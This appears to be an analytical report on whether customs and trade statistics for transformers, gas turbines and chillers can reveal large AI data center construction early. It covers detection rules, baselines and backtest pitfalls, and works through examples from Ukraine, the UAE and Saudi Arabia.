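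In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas turbines but signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. Its total under contract reached 116 GW, and it later forecast at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026). Customs statistics for that quarter could have recorded at most the 3 GW that shipped.

GE Vernova also reported $800 million of orders in the first half of 2026 for transformers that its factories around the world will make for US customers. Many of these transformers should eventually appear in US import statistics. For comparison, the United States imported about $1 billion of goods under code 8504.23 in all of 2022, though GE Vernova's figure may include smaller transformers that fall under other codes.

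Public order data are too coarse to find a particular site. GE Vernova's 116 GW covers about 100 customers in 26 countries, and only about 20% of it is for data centers. Individual buyers sometimes disclose a purchase, though a builder who wanted secrecy would not. Root reports in *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* that Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, announced in February 2026 that it had reserved a slot for one large turbine, years before delivery.

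Some orders are also never delivered. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers and utilities reserving production slots further and further ahead, which leads to delays and cancellations. An analyst who treated every reservation as a future facility would therefore overcount. A customs entry at least shows that somebody paid for a machine and received it.

Often the data center company doesn't order the equipment itself. Electrical Contractor reports that the average US wait for grid power has reached four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, including the time the utility takes to buy its own equipment and build substations. A transformer bought by the utility looks like any other grid investment in order books and customs records. The request for a grid connection may be the earliest sign of a data center, but GlobeSt notes that "phantom data centers" have also sought power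 without firm construction plans.

### Equipment that doesn't follow the sequence

Developers sometimes get equipment without ordering it for the site in question. The trade signal can then appear early, point to the wrong project or not appear at all.

When a company buys equipment for stock, the customs entry comes earlier. If the hypothetical developer had imported spare transformers in August 2024, the statistical office would have published the figure in October 2024, a year before the announcement. The analyst would see an unexplained rise in imports and might dismiss it when no site appeared. How often this happens with large units is unclear. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that many utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, but those are small units that serve a few houses and fall outside code 8504.23. Stockpiling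 a 100 MVA transformer costs about $3 million and requires storage space, so it is probably rarer, although developers with several sites under way have an obvious reason to do it.

A developer can also move equipment from a stalled project to a faster one. Epoch AI found that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. A company in that position could move its transformers elsewhere, though nothing suggests that Microsoft did. A move within the same country creates no new customs entry, and the original entry may be years old. A move across a border creates a second entry under the same code, so an analyst can count the same transformer twice, in two countries.

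Refurbished equipment may not appear in the trade data, because a transformer moved from one American site to another never passes through customs. The Coalition reports that Crusoe, the company building the Stargate campus in Abilene, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants as a stopgap. This is only one case, so the practice may not be common, but the developer of a large, well-funded campus found it worth doing.

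Turbine buyers have less reason to take early delivery. In Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog*, GE Vernova's management explains that many customers preferred a 2030 slot to a 2029 one because permits, fuel supply and construction take about three years. Those turbines should reach customs close to when the site can use them, so customs records would give little extra warning.

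### The list of known builds

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub is the best public list of known builds. It launched with 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with a combined IT load of 15.1 GW.

The researchers first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. They then look for each site in satellite images and identify it by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation. Local permits provide more detail. Data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the address, the owner and the number of buildings. This process doesn't use customs data, so a backtest against the hub would not be circular.

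Epoch AI estimates power mainly from the cooling equipment:

IT load = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimated the capacity of one unit from visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matches the capacity in a permit document. When they know the number of chips, they can also calculate the IT load from the power each chip draws.

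Epoch AI estimates that its IT load figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The model's estimate can be far off when someone misidentifies the equipment. The researchers first calculated 1.5 GW for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the error because the building was too small for that load.

Some of the dates are observed and others are inferred. The researchers date the start of construction from when land clearing or building work becomes visible or when a permit confirms it. Free satellite images arrive about every three days, though cloud can hide a site for longer. For first operation, the researchers look for documents or images that indicate a live electrical load. If they find none, they estimate the date as 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment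 is not yet in place. Some start dates are hard to define. According to GlobeSt, Meta began Prometheus in 2017 as a conventional data center and converted it to AI in early 2025.

Among the sites in the launch edition, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a separate estimate of one to two years for a data center costing about $3 billion and two to three years for one costing $10 billion or more. Projected dates tend to slip. At launch, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026. The loads it listed in late November imply that two had done so, a third probably had, and the other two were still well short.

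The hub mostly covers the United States. Epoch AI's overview doesn't count the foreign sites and names only two, DayOne Nusajaya (473 MW of IT load) and DayOne Kempas, both in Malaysia. Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa account for 36 of the 96 sites, and several of the largest sites are in other US states, so fewer than 60 are abroad, and probably far fewer. Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold abroad to balance its coverage.

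### What a backtest inherits from the list

Epoch AI expects the hub to miss some obscure sites altogether, and many of the sites it leaves out are smaller than 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the hub covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A hit rate calculated from the hub therefore applies to large and mostly well-publicised data centers, and it probably overstates how often the rule would find a typical one.

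The false-alarm rate has the opposite problem. Suppose an analyst runs a rule on 20 country-years that appear to have no large AI data center, and the rule flags five. The false-alarm rate looks like 25%. If one of the five flags came from a real data center that isn't in the hub, the true rate is four out of 19, or 21%. The analyst can't correct for this without finding the missing site. Cancelled projects can also look like false alarms, because the hub includes planned sites only after construction has started. A developer who imports transformers and then abandons the site before breaking ground would leave a trade record that matches no known build.

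Errors in the dates matter most in the energization test. The worked example gave three months of warning, and Epoch AI assumes by default that a site begins operating five months after its roof is finished. If a site really took three months, the hub would date its first operation two months too late, and two of the three months of warning would be an artefact. Epoch AI also cautions that some companies call a site "operational" when it first has power and others when its computers start. The analyst should look for a utility's or operator's own record of energization and use the hub's date only as a fallback.

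Errors in the size estimates matter most near the detection threshold. If Epoch AI lists a Malaysian site at 300 MW, just above the roughly 290 MW needed to stand out there, its true IT load could easily be from about 215 MW to 420 MW. If the rule missed such a site, the analyst couldn't tell whether the rule had failed or the site had been too small to detect.

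## The detection rule and how to score it

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments search import and export records for "unusual or unexplained patterns". To test that suggestion on known builds, an analyst needs a definition of "unusual" exact enough that two people with the same data would raise the same flags. A rule of that kind has six steps:

1. Choose the HS codes.
2. For each past month, take the import series as the statistical office had published it by then.
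3. Fit a baseline to the preceding years.
4. Flag the country when its imports over the latest 12 months exceed the baseline by a fixed margin.
5. Combine the flags from different codes into one answer.
6. Compare the answers with the list of known builds, and record hits, misses, false alarms and warning times.

Before looking at the known builds, the analyst has to settle the first five steps and decide what counts as a hit. A sensible choice is a flag published within the 24 months before a site is energized. A longer window gives the rule more chances to succeed by luck. A rule that raises a chance flag in 5% of years has a 10% chance of a lucky hit in a two-year window and a 23% chance in a five-year one.

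### Choosing the codes

Analysts who look for signs of nuclear weapons programmes have already worked out a way to choose codes. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, mapped world trade in nuclear goods for export-control officials using public customs data. They ranked HS codes with this formula:

P(nuclear | HS) = P(nuclear | NSG) × P(NSG | HS)

The vertical bar means "given", and NSG is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that keeps lists of goods to control. Trade-control experts estimated P(NSG | HS), the share of trade under an HS code that meets a specification on those lists. Nuclear specialists estimated P(nuclear | NSG), the share of the listed good that goes to nuclear uses. Both groups gave estimates only to the nearest order of magnitude.

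The formula leaves out goods that don't meet the listed specification but still go to nuclear uses, so it probably understates relevance a little. Seventeen commodities remained, which the Atlas grades from Highest to Low. Five are graded Highest, including uranium ore and nuclear reactors. Heavy water is High, machinery for separating isotopes is Medium, and nickel powder and tungsten articles are Low.

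The same two questions apply to data centers. What share of the trade under a code is the equipment in question, and what share of that equipment goes to data centers? The table gives rough estimates of both shares, to the nearest power of ten.

| Code | Equipment | Share of the code that is this equipment | Share of this equipment going to data centers | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8504.23 | Large transformers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
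| 8411.82 | Large gas turbines | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8418.69 | Water chillers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 8504 (whole heading) | Large transformers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Only two of these entries are based on published figures. Large transformers made up 12% of the UAE's imports under heading 8504 in 2023, and data centers account for about 20% of the turbine capacity GE Vernova has under contract. The first two codes get a 1 because their definitions describe the equipment itself. The other entries are assumptions. The relevance to AI is lower still, since many data centers hold no AI chips.

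A relevance score helps with choosing codes, but it can't replace a backtest. The score estimates how likely an average dollar of trade under a code is to be for the use in question, while a detection rule depends on how likely an unusual rise is to be caused by that use. A code with low relevance could still work well if its other buyers order the same amount every year. Versino and colleagues don't claim to detect anything with the *Nuclear Trade Atlas*. The newest edition (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the codes include non-nuclear items and offers them as a "macroscopic view" of possible nuclear trade.

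An algorithm could choose the codes instead of experts. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* applied machine learning to trade data to predict the risk of nuclear proliferation. The most important code was 360300, which the study describes as explosives for signaling, followed by inorganic bases and a type of pump. None of the three is on the Atlas's list. These goods may be connected to proliferation, but a wide search turns up some accidental matches. The Harmonized System has about 5,000 commodity groups, and even if none were related to proliferation, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 250.

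There are too few known data centers to rule out chance matches. Suppose an irrelevant code has a one-in-four chance of rising sharply in any one country during the construction period. Its chance of rising sharply in all four countries is then 0.4%, so about 20 of the 5,000 codes would have a perfect record by luck.

### Fitting the baseline

For monthly data, a reasonable baseline is:

log(imports) = a + b × time + seasonal effect + c × planned capacity + error

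The model uses a logarithm because imports tend to vary by a percentage rather than by a fixed sum. The coefficient b captures the trend, and the seasonal effect is a separate constant for each calendar month. Planned capacity is the megawatts of power stations and substations that utilities had already scheduled for that period. The analyst estimates the constants from earlier data, for example the previous five years, and uses them to predict current imports.

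Monthly figures for large transformers vary widely, and a small country may import none in some months, which leaves the logarithm undefined. Adding up the latest 12 months solves most of this. It also makes the seasonal term unnecessary, because every 12-month total contains each calendar month once.

The planned-capacity term is the most useful and the riskiest part of the baseline. Without it, the rule will flag solar farms and gas-fired power stations that the government announced years ago. But a grid plan may also include the data center's own substation, in which case the baseline predicts the imports that the rule should flag. The analyst can remove projects that the plan links to a data center, though the plan might list a secret site's substation as ordinary industrial supply.

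The earlier threshold of two standard deviations is too lenient. Its one-in-40 chance of a false flag assumes that the analyst knows the true average and spread. When the analyst estimates both from five years of data, as for the UAE, a normal year crosses the threshold by chance about one time in 14. With three years, as for Saudi Arabia, this happens about one time in nine.

The analyst should also freeze the baseline once the rule raises a flag. Otherwise the imports for the first building become part of the baseline, and the imports for the second and third no longer look unusual.

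A simpler rule uses no model and flags any large change from the same period a year earlier. It needs little data, and anyone can check it. Its main defect is that it flags recoveries as surges. Saudi transformer imports rose 78% in 2019 but were still more than 40% below their 2017 level, and a rule with a 50% margin would have flagged that year.

### Borrowing the baseline from other countries

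A model of one country's past can't predict a worldwide shock such as the recent rise in transformer prices, but a comparison group can correct for it. If the target country's imports rise 50% while those of similar countries rise 30%, the analyst treats only the 20-point difference as unusual.

Countries similar enough to the target are hard to find. Synthetic control, a method from economics, instead compares the target with a weighted mix of several countries that reproduces its past imports. Suppose the target imported $100 million of transformers in one year and $110 million in the next. Country A imported $80 million and $90 million, and country B imported $120 million and $130 million. An equal mix of the two matches the target in both years. If A then imports $95 million and B imports $135 million, the mix predicts $115 million for the target. If the target actually imports $150 million,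 the excess is $35 million.

To judge whether a $35 million gap is large, the analyst treats each comparison country in turn as the target, builds a mix for it, and ranks all the gaps. The real target has a one-in-20 chance of having the largest gap by luck if there are 19 comparison countries, and a one-in-five chance if there are four, so a small comparison group can't give a strong result however large the gap is.

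Versino and colleagues use another measure, revealed comparative advantage, that could serve the same purpose. It is a good's share of a country's trade divided by its share of world trade. If transformers make up 0.05% of a country's imports and 0.04% of world trade, the ratio is 1.25. A price rise that affects every country equally raises both shares and leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. But the ratio also changes for irrelevant reasons, such as a fall in the country's oil imports.

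All these comparisons need countries that the AI boom hasn't affected, and those are becoming hard to find. Data centers have helped create a shortage of transformers, so a country without data centers may import fewer transformers because American or Malaysian buyers outbid it. The target's excess then looks larger than it is.

### How a useless rule can look good

Most errors in a backtest come from using information that nobody had at the time. For example, the analyst might try margins of 20%, 30% and 40% on Malaysia and keep the one that catches its data centers, or might choose codes from Waugh's list. Either way, the rule is based partly on known builds, so its hit rate shows little about how well it would detect new ones. A partial remedy is to choose codes and margins using some countries and score the rule on others, though four countries are very few to split.

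Revised data cause a similar problem. Suppose a statistical office first reports $4 million of transformer imports for August, then raises the figure to $9 million six months later, when late declarations arrive. An analyst who downloads the series today sees a jump in August and credits the rule with six months of warning that it couldn't have given. The database behind the Nuclear Trade Atlas has this defect. It reconciles importers' and exporters' records, which improves accuracy, but the edition published in 2023 ends with 2020. Such data can help fit a baseline but can't show when a warning would have come.

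Annual totals can make a late signal look early. If a site energizes in March and imports transformers for its next building in October, the annual total will be high. An analyst who relies only on that total would record a hit for the year, although most of the equipment arrived seven months after the site energized.

The most serious problem may be the number of checks the rule makes. Checking one code each for transformers, turbines and chillers every month adds up to 36 checks per country-year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false flag, the expected number of false flags is 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, whether or not the checks are independent. If they are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in a year is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Overlapping 12-month totals make flags cluster, so the true probability would be somewhat lower.

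If a rule with no skill had an 84% chance of flagging each country in a given year, it would have about a 50% chance of flagging all four countries in the test that year (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50).

The analyst can hold the error rate for the whole year to about 5% by lowering the rate per check to about 0.14%. On a bell curve, this raises the margin from about 1.6 standard deviations to 3, so the smallest data center the rule can detect becomes about 80% larger. The analyst can also require transformers and chillers to rise within the same year, as the estimates of trace size suggested. With monthly checks at a 5% error rate, each code has a 46% chance of at least one false flag in a year, and both will have one in 21% of years. Checking each code once a year instead lowers that to 0.25%. Both of these combined figures assume that the two codes rise independently of each other.

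### Four countries are too few

If the rule flags all four countries before their data centers energize, its hit rate is 100%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be much lower. The usual exact 95% interval includes every true rate that would produce a result this good at least 2.5% of the time. A rule with a true hit rate p succeeds four times out of four with probability p⁴, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.40, so the interval runs from about 40% to 100%. With three hits out of four, the interval is even wider, from 19% to 99%.

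The analyst would need 17 hits in a row to show that the true hit rate exceeds 80%. The many US sites in Epoch AI's data can't provide 17 separate tests, because they all share one national import series.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. In the earlier example of five flags in 20 country-years, the interval around the 25% false-alarm rate runs from 9% to 49%. Combined with four hits in four tries, the best estimate of the likelihood ratio is 4. Using the extremes of both intervals, the ratio could be as low as 0.8, which would make a flag very weak evidence against a large AI data center, or as high as about 12. Analysts can't add more countries with large AI data centers to the test, but they can add more of the well over one hundred countries without one. Most of the achievable improvement would therefore come from a more precise false-alarm rate.

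### Ukraine as a placebo country

Ukraine shows why the test needs placebo countries, meaning countries without a large AI buildout. Its imports of transformers, inductors and chokes more than doubled in 2024, to $596 million, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, which reports the customs service's figures (*Ukraine increases imports of transformers by 2.4 times in Jan-May*, 2025). They rose another 88% in 2025, to $1.12 billion (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). Almost any rule would have flagged both years, but Ukraine is not known to have a large AI data center.

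The war is the obvious explanation for the rise in Ukraine's transformer imports. Russia has attacked the country's energy system nearly 6,000 times since the full-scale invasion began, according to Energy Ministry figures in *Racing against the next winter* (2026), a report from the Warsaw research centre OSW. The International Energy Agency, citing the same ministry, reports more than 3,100 disruptions to the power sector between March and September 2025. NV's *Преимущественно из Китая. Украина в разы увеличила импорт важнейшего для энергосистемы оборудования* (2025), an article on the import surge, reports that the grid operator Ukrenergo received three replacement high-voltage autotransformers from the UN Development Programme. In October 2024 Ukrenergo also began receiving large transformers through a World Bank project. Transformer Magazine's *Ukraine imports $338 M in transformers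 from China* (2025) likewise connects the rise to rebuilding.

But the product group may be much broader than its name suggests. It appears to be HS heading 8504, which also covers static converters, according to *Аналіз регуляторного впливу* (2025), an impact analysis of a customs rule by Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. Static converters include the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the mains, and Ukrainian customs does clear some inverters under 8504, according to UNN's *The Customs Service explained the peculiarities of customs clearance*. Households and firms had good reason to buy them. SMM's *Ukraine Adds 1.5 GW Solar in 2025* (2026) reports that solar installations nearly doubled in 2025, with commercial and utility-scale buyers adding batteries to cope with blackouts.

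Chinese export records suggest that inverters shipped directly from China explain only a small part of the rise. In *1-2月逆变器出口数据月报*, a broker's report based on Chinese customs data, 张 and 皮 (2025) put inverter exports to Ukraine at 301 million yuan in 2024. That is about $42 million, or a tenth of the imports from China that Ukraine recorded in the whole product group. In January and February 2025 the exports were only 23 million yuan, about $3 million, while Ukraine recorded $252 million of imports from China in this group in the first quarter. The Chinese figures for Ukraine would leave out other kinds of converter and any inverters that travelled through the Netherlands, a European hub for these goods.

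The ministry's figures also cast some doubt on the idea that donors are replacing giant transformers. The ministry estimates a year's duty and VAT on transformers bought through one international fund at about €12 million, which at Ukrainian rates implies about €46 million of goods. It also counts 1,052 units in 2024. If both figures describe the same shipments, the average unit cost about €44,000, far too little for a transformer above 10,000 kVA.

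The war therefore very likely caused the surge, through both grid repair and private purchases of backup power, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Six-digit customs data would show how much of the rise falls under 8504.23. Even a small share would be enough to trigger a false detection. If large transformers made up 12% of the $524 million increase, as they did of the UAE's imports under this heading, that would be about $63 million, almost exactly the amount expected from a 1 GW data center.

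The same cause also made the monthly signal very uneven. The table applies a year-on-year rule with a 50% margin to months with an available growth rate. The January and March figures come from *Імпорт трансформаторів в Україну зріс на 81% порівняно з минулим роком* (2026), a Censor.net news article, the April 2025 figure comes from Transformer Magazine, and the rest come from Interfax-Ukraine.

| Month | Change from a year earlier | Result |
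|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sixfold | Flag |
| April 2025 | +50% | On the line |
| May 2025 | +87.5% | Flag |
| January 2026 | −23% | No flag |
| March 2026 | 3.2-fold | Flag |
| October 2026 | +38.7% | No flag |

An analyst watching these months would have seen the signal appear and disappear while the attacks continued. January 2026 looked calm only because January 2025 had been so high.

Combining codes for power equipment wouldn't have removed the false alarm. Imports of generating sets and converters rose 2.3-fold in 2025 and battery imports rose 55%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's power generator imports drop 39% as electric motor imports surge* (2026). Ukraine had also exempted generating equipment and batteries from duty and VAT in July 2024, and tax changes alone can move imports. Requiring a rise in chiller imports might have worked better, since grid damage doesn't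 increase demand for chillers, but we would need Ukrainian chiller data to check this.

Comparison countries wouldn't have helped either. Poland and Romania didn't have thousands of attacks on their power systems, so comparing Ukraine with a synthetic control built from its neighbours would still have shown a large excess specific to Ukraine. Comparison groups and synthetic controls can remove worldwide shocks but not local ones, whether the cause is a data center or a war.

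An intelligence analyst wouldn't have been misled by Ukraine's flag, because everyone knew about the war. But an analyst who explains away flags in placebo countries has to look just as hard for innocent explanations in the countries with known builds. Accepting every flag there as a hit while dismissing Ukraine's makes the likelihood ratio too high.

It is probably fairest to write down the exclusions before running the rule, such as any country at war on its own territory, and to report the false-alarm rate with and without the excluded countries. The difference can be large. Ten placebo countries over 2024 and 2025 give 20 country-years, so two flags from Ukraine alone would put the false-alarm rate at 10%. Those two flags also have the same cause, so the 20 country-years contain less independent information than an exact interval assumes.

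## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The test cannot be run in full for either Gulf state. In late 2026 the UAE had one very large AI data center close to opening, and Saudi Arabia had none. Public figures for large transformers end in 2023 for the UAE and 2022 for Saudi Arabia, before most of the relevant equipment could have arrived. The UAE therefore offers a partial test, while Saudi Arabia mainly shows what result the rule gives in a country that is rapidly expanding its grid but has barely begun to build AI data centers.

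### Stargate UAE

The UAE's main known build is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data center and the first part of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati and US presidents attended the unveiling on 15 May 2025, when the developers also broke ground, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is building it. G42 said nuclear, solar and gas-fired plants would power the campus, as Maccioni reported for Reuters.

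The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that the project had bought all its long-lead equipment (the items with the longest delivery times) by October 2025. Some of it had already arrived, according to Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*. That is surprisingly fast. Rystad Energy puts the wait for most power transformers above 12 months, so one ordered after the May announcement would probably not have arrived by autumn. Khazna may have ordered before the announcement or drawn on stock. The early deliveries may also have been equipment with a shorter lead time, such as chillers, which Linesight says can take as little as 20 weeks.

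In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026. He said that more than 5,000 workers were on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The project seems to have missed that date. In October 2026, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished. At the end of that month, Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, still expected it before the end of the year. A search found no published energization date, so the exact warning time can't be calculated yet.

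Microsoft is also adding 200 MW in the UAE through Khazna, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). The Dubai telecoms company du already runs one AI cluster of 5.1 MW and another of at least 13 MW, and plans a park of up to 1 GW, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). Du says its facilities draw 1.4 to 1.6 times their computing load, so the 5.1 MW cluster needs about 8 MW of supply. A transformer of that size is too small for code 8504.23, so it would not appear in customs data for that code.

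Du's overhead is higher than the 1.3 in the earlier calculation. If 1.5 is typical of the Gulf, transformers for 1 GW of computing cost about $72 million rather than $62 million. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would add $14 million to imports, and Microsoft's 200 MW would bring the total to $29 million, about half of the $54 million needed to stand out in the UAE's data. With the high inputs for price and redundancy, the two projects together would add about $76 million and exceed the $54 million, but only if all the equipment arrived in one year.

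The remaining 800 MW might not help much. An executive on the project told The National in October 2025 that he aimed to finish the whole cluster within three years, but Gulf News reported no confirmed dates beyond the first 200 MW. Even on the three-year schedule, the transformers for the full 1 GW would add only about $24 million a year.

### Four turbines from Italy

The largest import connected with the campus is probably a set of gas turbines. *Ansaldo Energia Supplies AE94.3A Turbines, Generators for Al Dhafra Plant* (Cook, 2025) reported that TAQA, Abu Dhabi's national energy company, ordered four AE94.3A turbines from the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia for a new 1 GW plant at Al Dhafra. The article appeared on 12 May 2025, three days before the presidents unveiled the campus.

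*Ansaldo to supply Dhafra gas turbines*, an article in the Middle East business magazine MEED, connects the plant to AI. MEED reported that TAQA was buying the plant on a fast track. Industry sources had told the magazine the year before that the plant was meant to support the UAE's national AI strategy. A careful reader of the trade press could therefore have suspected a large AI build before the announcement, and well before the turbines reached a port.

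The turbines' location is less clear. Aigazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity* cites SemiAnalysis for the claim that Stargate UAE will run on four on-site Ansaldo turbines, which would produce up to 1.3 GW, or about 1 GW in desert heat. The model, number and usable output match TAQA's order, so these are very likely the same machines. But Aigazine is a weak source for the location, and the other reports describe a TAQA power plant next to a large solar park. The customs entry would look the same for either location.

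At the earlier price of $400 to $600 per kW, a plant of 1,000 to 1,100 MW needs turbines worth $400 million to $660 million, which is 2.5 to 4 times what the UAE spent on large transformers in 2023. A rise of that size would probably trigger a flag under code 8411.82, but an analyst would learn little from it because the UAE regularly buys turbines for ordinary power stations. In June 2026, Siemens Energy won an order for three gas turbines for the 2.6 GW Taweelah C plant (Mishra, 2026, *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*). A longer copy of the MEED article also mentions a 3.3 GW plant at Al-Nouf, for which the state utility had begun seeking bidders.

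The turbines also come late. Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project* gives May 2027 as the planned start, after the date now expected for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. If installation takes about a year, which is a guess, the turbines reached the UAE around spring 2026. They could have appeared in Italy's export records by that summer, a few months before the first phase opened. A search found no published figure for those exports and no import series for gas turbines or chillers in either Gulf country. An analyst with access to Italy's monthly records could check the shipment.

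### The rise in 2023

The UAE's imports under heading 8504, which covers transformers and other equipment, rose 27% in 2023, from $1.04 billion to $1.32 billion, according to TrendEconomy. The dataset is dated January 2024, which would be quick for a full-year total. If that date is right, a rule with a 20% margin would have flagged the UAE about 16 months before Stargate UAE was announced, an apparent success for the method.

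The flag would very likely have been a coincidence. It would have come almost three years before the first phase opened, outside the 24-month window for a hit. Large transformers can account for only a small part of the $282 million increase. The UAE imported $158 million of them in 2023. If it imported as little in 2022 as in 2018, the weakest year from 2015 to 2019, they would account for $48 million of the increase, or about a sixth.

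Static converters, such as solar inverters and power supplies, account for most of the UAE's imports under heading 8504, at $926 million. The UAE exported $485 million of converters in the same year, so many of the imports were probably re-exported. The UAE's imports of all goods also rose by about 12%. At that rate, imports under heading 8504 would have grown by about $124 million, or 44% of the actual increase. Some of the rest may have gone into data centers, but the published figures don't separate equipment for data centers from equipment for solar farms or consumer electronics.

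The UAE's 2023 imports under code 8504.23, which covers large transformers, were $158 million. That is only half a standard deviation above the 2015–2019 average, so the rule does not flag it. The figure looks even more ordinary after allowing for goods that left the country again. The anonymous statistical page *United Arab Emirates* reports $6.4 million in exports of large transformers in 2019, and a companion page with the same title lists $4.7 million of that as re-exports. By 2023 exports had reached $53 million.

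| UAE, millions of dollars | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of large transformers | 123 | 158 |
| Exports of large transformers | 6 | 53 |
| Imports minus exports | 117 | 105 |
| Imports of dry-type transformers above 500 kVA | 69 | 38 |

Subtracting all exports from imports underestimates the imported transformers that stayed in the UAE, because some exports were made there. If re-exports were the same share of exports in 2023 as in 2019, the UAE kept about $119 million of imported large transformers in 2023, compared with $118 million in 2019. Prices rose between those years, so the number of transformers it kept probably fell.

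The last row covers dry-type transformers, which have no liquid insulation and often stand indoors. The 2019 value comes from a third page, *United Arab Emirates*. A boom in data center construction should have raised these imports, since data halls need many smaller transformers, but they fell by 45%. This is weak evidence against a boom, because data centers can also use liquid-filled units or buy from a local factory.

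### 2024 and after

Trading Economics, a website that republishes customs data from the United Nations' Comtrade database, has newer figures for individual supplier countries. The table compares its 2024 import figures under heading 8504 with TrendEconomy's for 2023. The 2024 figures come from *United Arab Emirates Imports from China of Electrical, electronic equipment* and the matching pages for the United States, Turkey and South Korea.

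| Supplier | 2023 ($ million) | 2024 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 506 | 568 | +12% |
| United States | 102 | 115 | +12% |
| Turkey | 61 | 46 | −24% |
| South Korea | 60 | 22 | −64% |
| All four | 729 | 751 | +3% |

These four countries supplied 55% of imports under the heading in 2023. For the whole heading to rise 20% in 2024, imports from all other countries would have had to rise 41%, which is possible but seems unlikely. Imports from South Korea fell, although it was the world's second-largest exporter of large transformers in 2019 and would have been an obvious supplier if the UAE had been stocking up on large units in the year before the announcement.

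Some of Stargate UAE's equipment arrived in 2025, so that year matters most. Trading Economics last updated these pages in May and June 2026, and the newest year they showed was still 2024. The website may lag behind the official data. If it doesn't, the UAE's 2025 total came out in the second half of 2026 at the earliest, only a few months before the first phase was due to open.

Exporters' records should be available sooner. The broker's report on inverter exports to Ukraine shows that Chinese customs figures separate goods by destination and month, so there should be a series for large transformers sent to the UAE. The published 2025 figures found for this report cover China's exports to the world, so they can't show whether shipments to Abu Dhabi rose.

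### What the UAE's own officials can see

About a sixth of the UAE's total imports in 2023 had no usable commodity code. Trade Bottlenecks' *Extreme Import Bottlenecks* lists $78.7 billion of imports that year under code 9999, for goods "not specified according to kind", with no country of origin for almost all of them. The transformers for a 1 GW data center would make up less than 0.1% of this amount. Nothing suggests that transformers were among these goods, but an analyst who relies on the UAE's records can't rule it out. Exporters' records can help, because the exporting country normally assigns its own code.

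The Emirati government is in a much better position because importers need official approval before they bring in electric transformers above 500 kVA, air-conditioning and cooling machines, or thermal alternators, according to the IEA's *List of goods subject to import and export restrictions*. An application presumably names the importer and the goods, and the government receives it before the shipment rather than months afterward. The 500 kVA threshold is one-twentieth of the minimum for code 8504.23, so the rule covers the small transformers beside the data halls as well as the large ones at the substation.

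Outsiders don't see these approvals. If the UAE joined an agreement that limited AI development, inspectors could ask to see them, and they would probably be more useful than any published statistic. They would be much less useful against a government that was itself hiding a site.

### Saudi Arabia's announced gigawatts

Most of Saudi Arabia's large AI projects involve Humain, a state-controlled AI company. Humain aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Much less was under construction in autumn 2026.

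The table draws on that article, EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026) and three MEED reports: *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) and *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

| Project | Announced size | Stage in autumn 2026 | First capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
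| Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast (Humain and DataVolt) | 1.5 GW | Building the first 100 MW since about September | Late 2027 |
| Riyadh (Humain and Center3) | 50 MW | Contract awarded for the first 16.2 MW | Early 2028 |
| Humain and Al Moammar Information Systems | 250 MW | First work orders issued in October | Not given |
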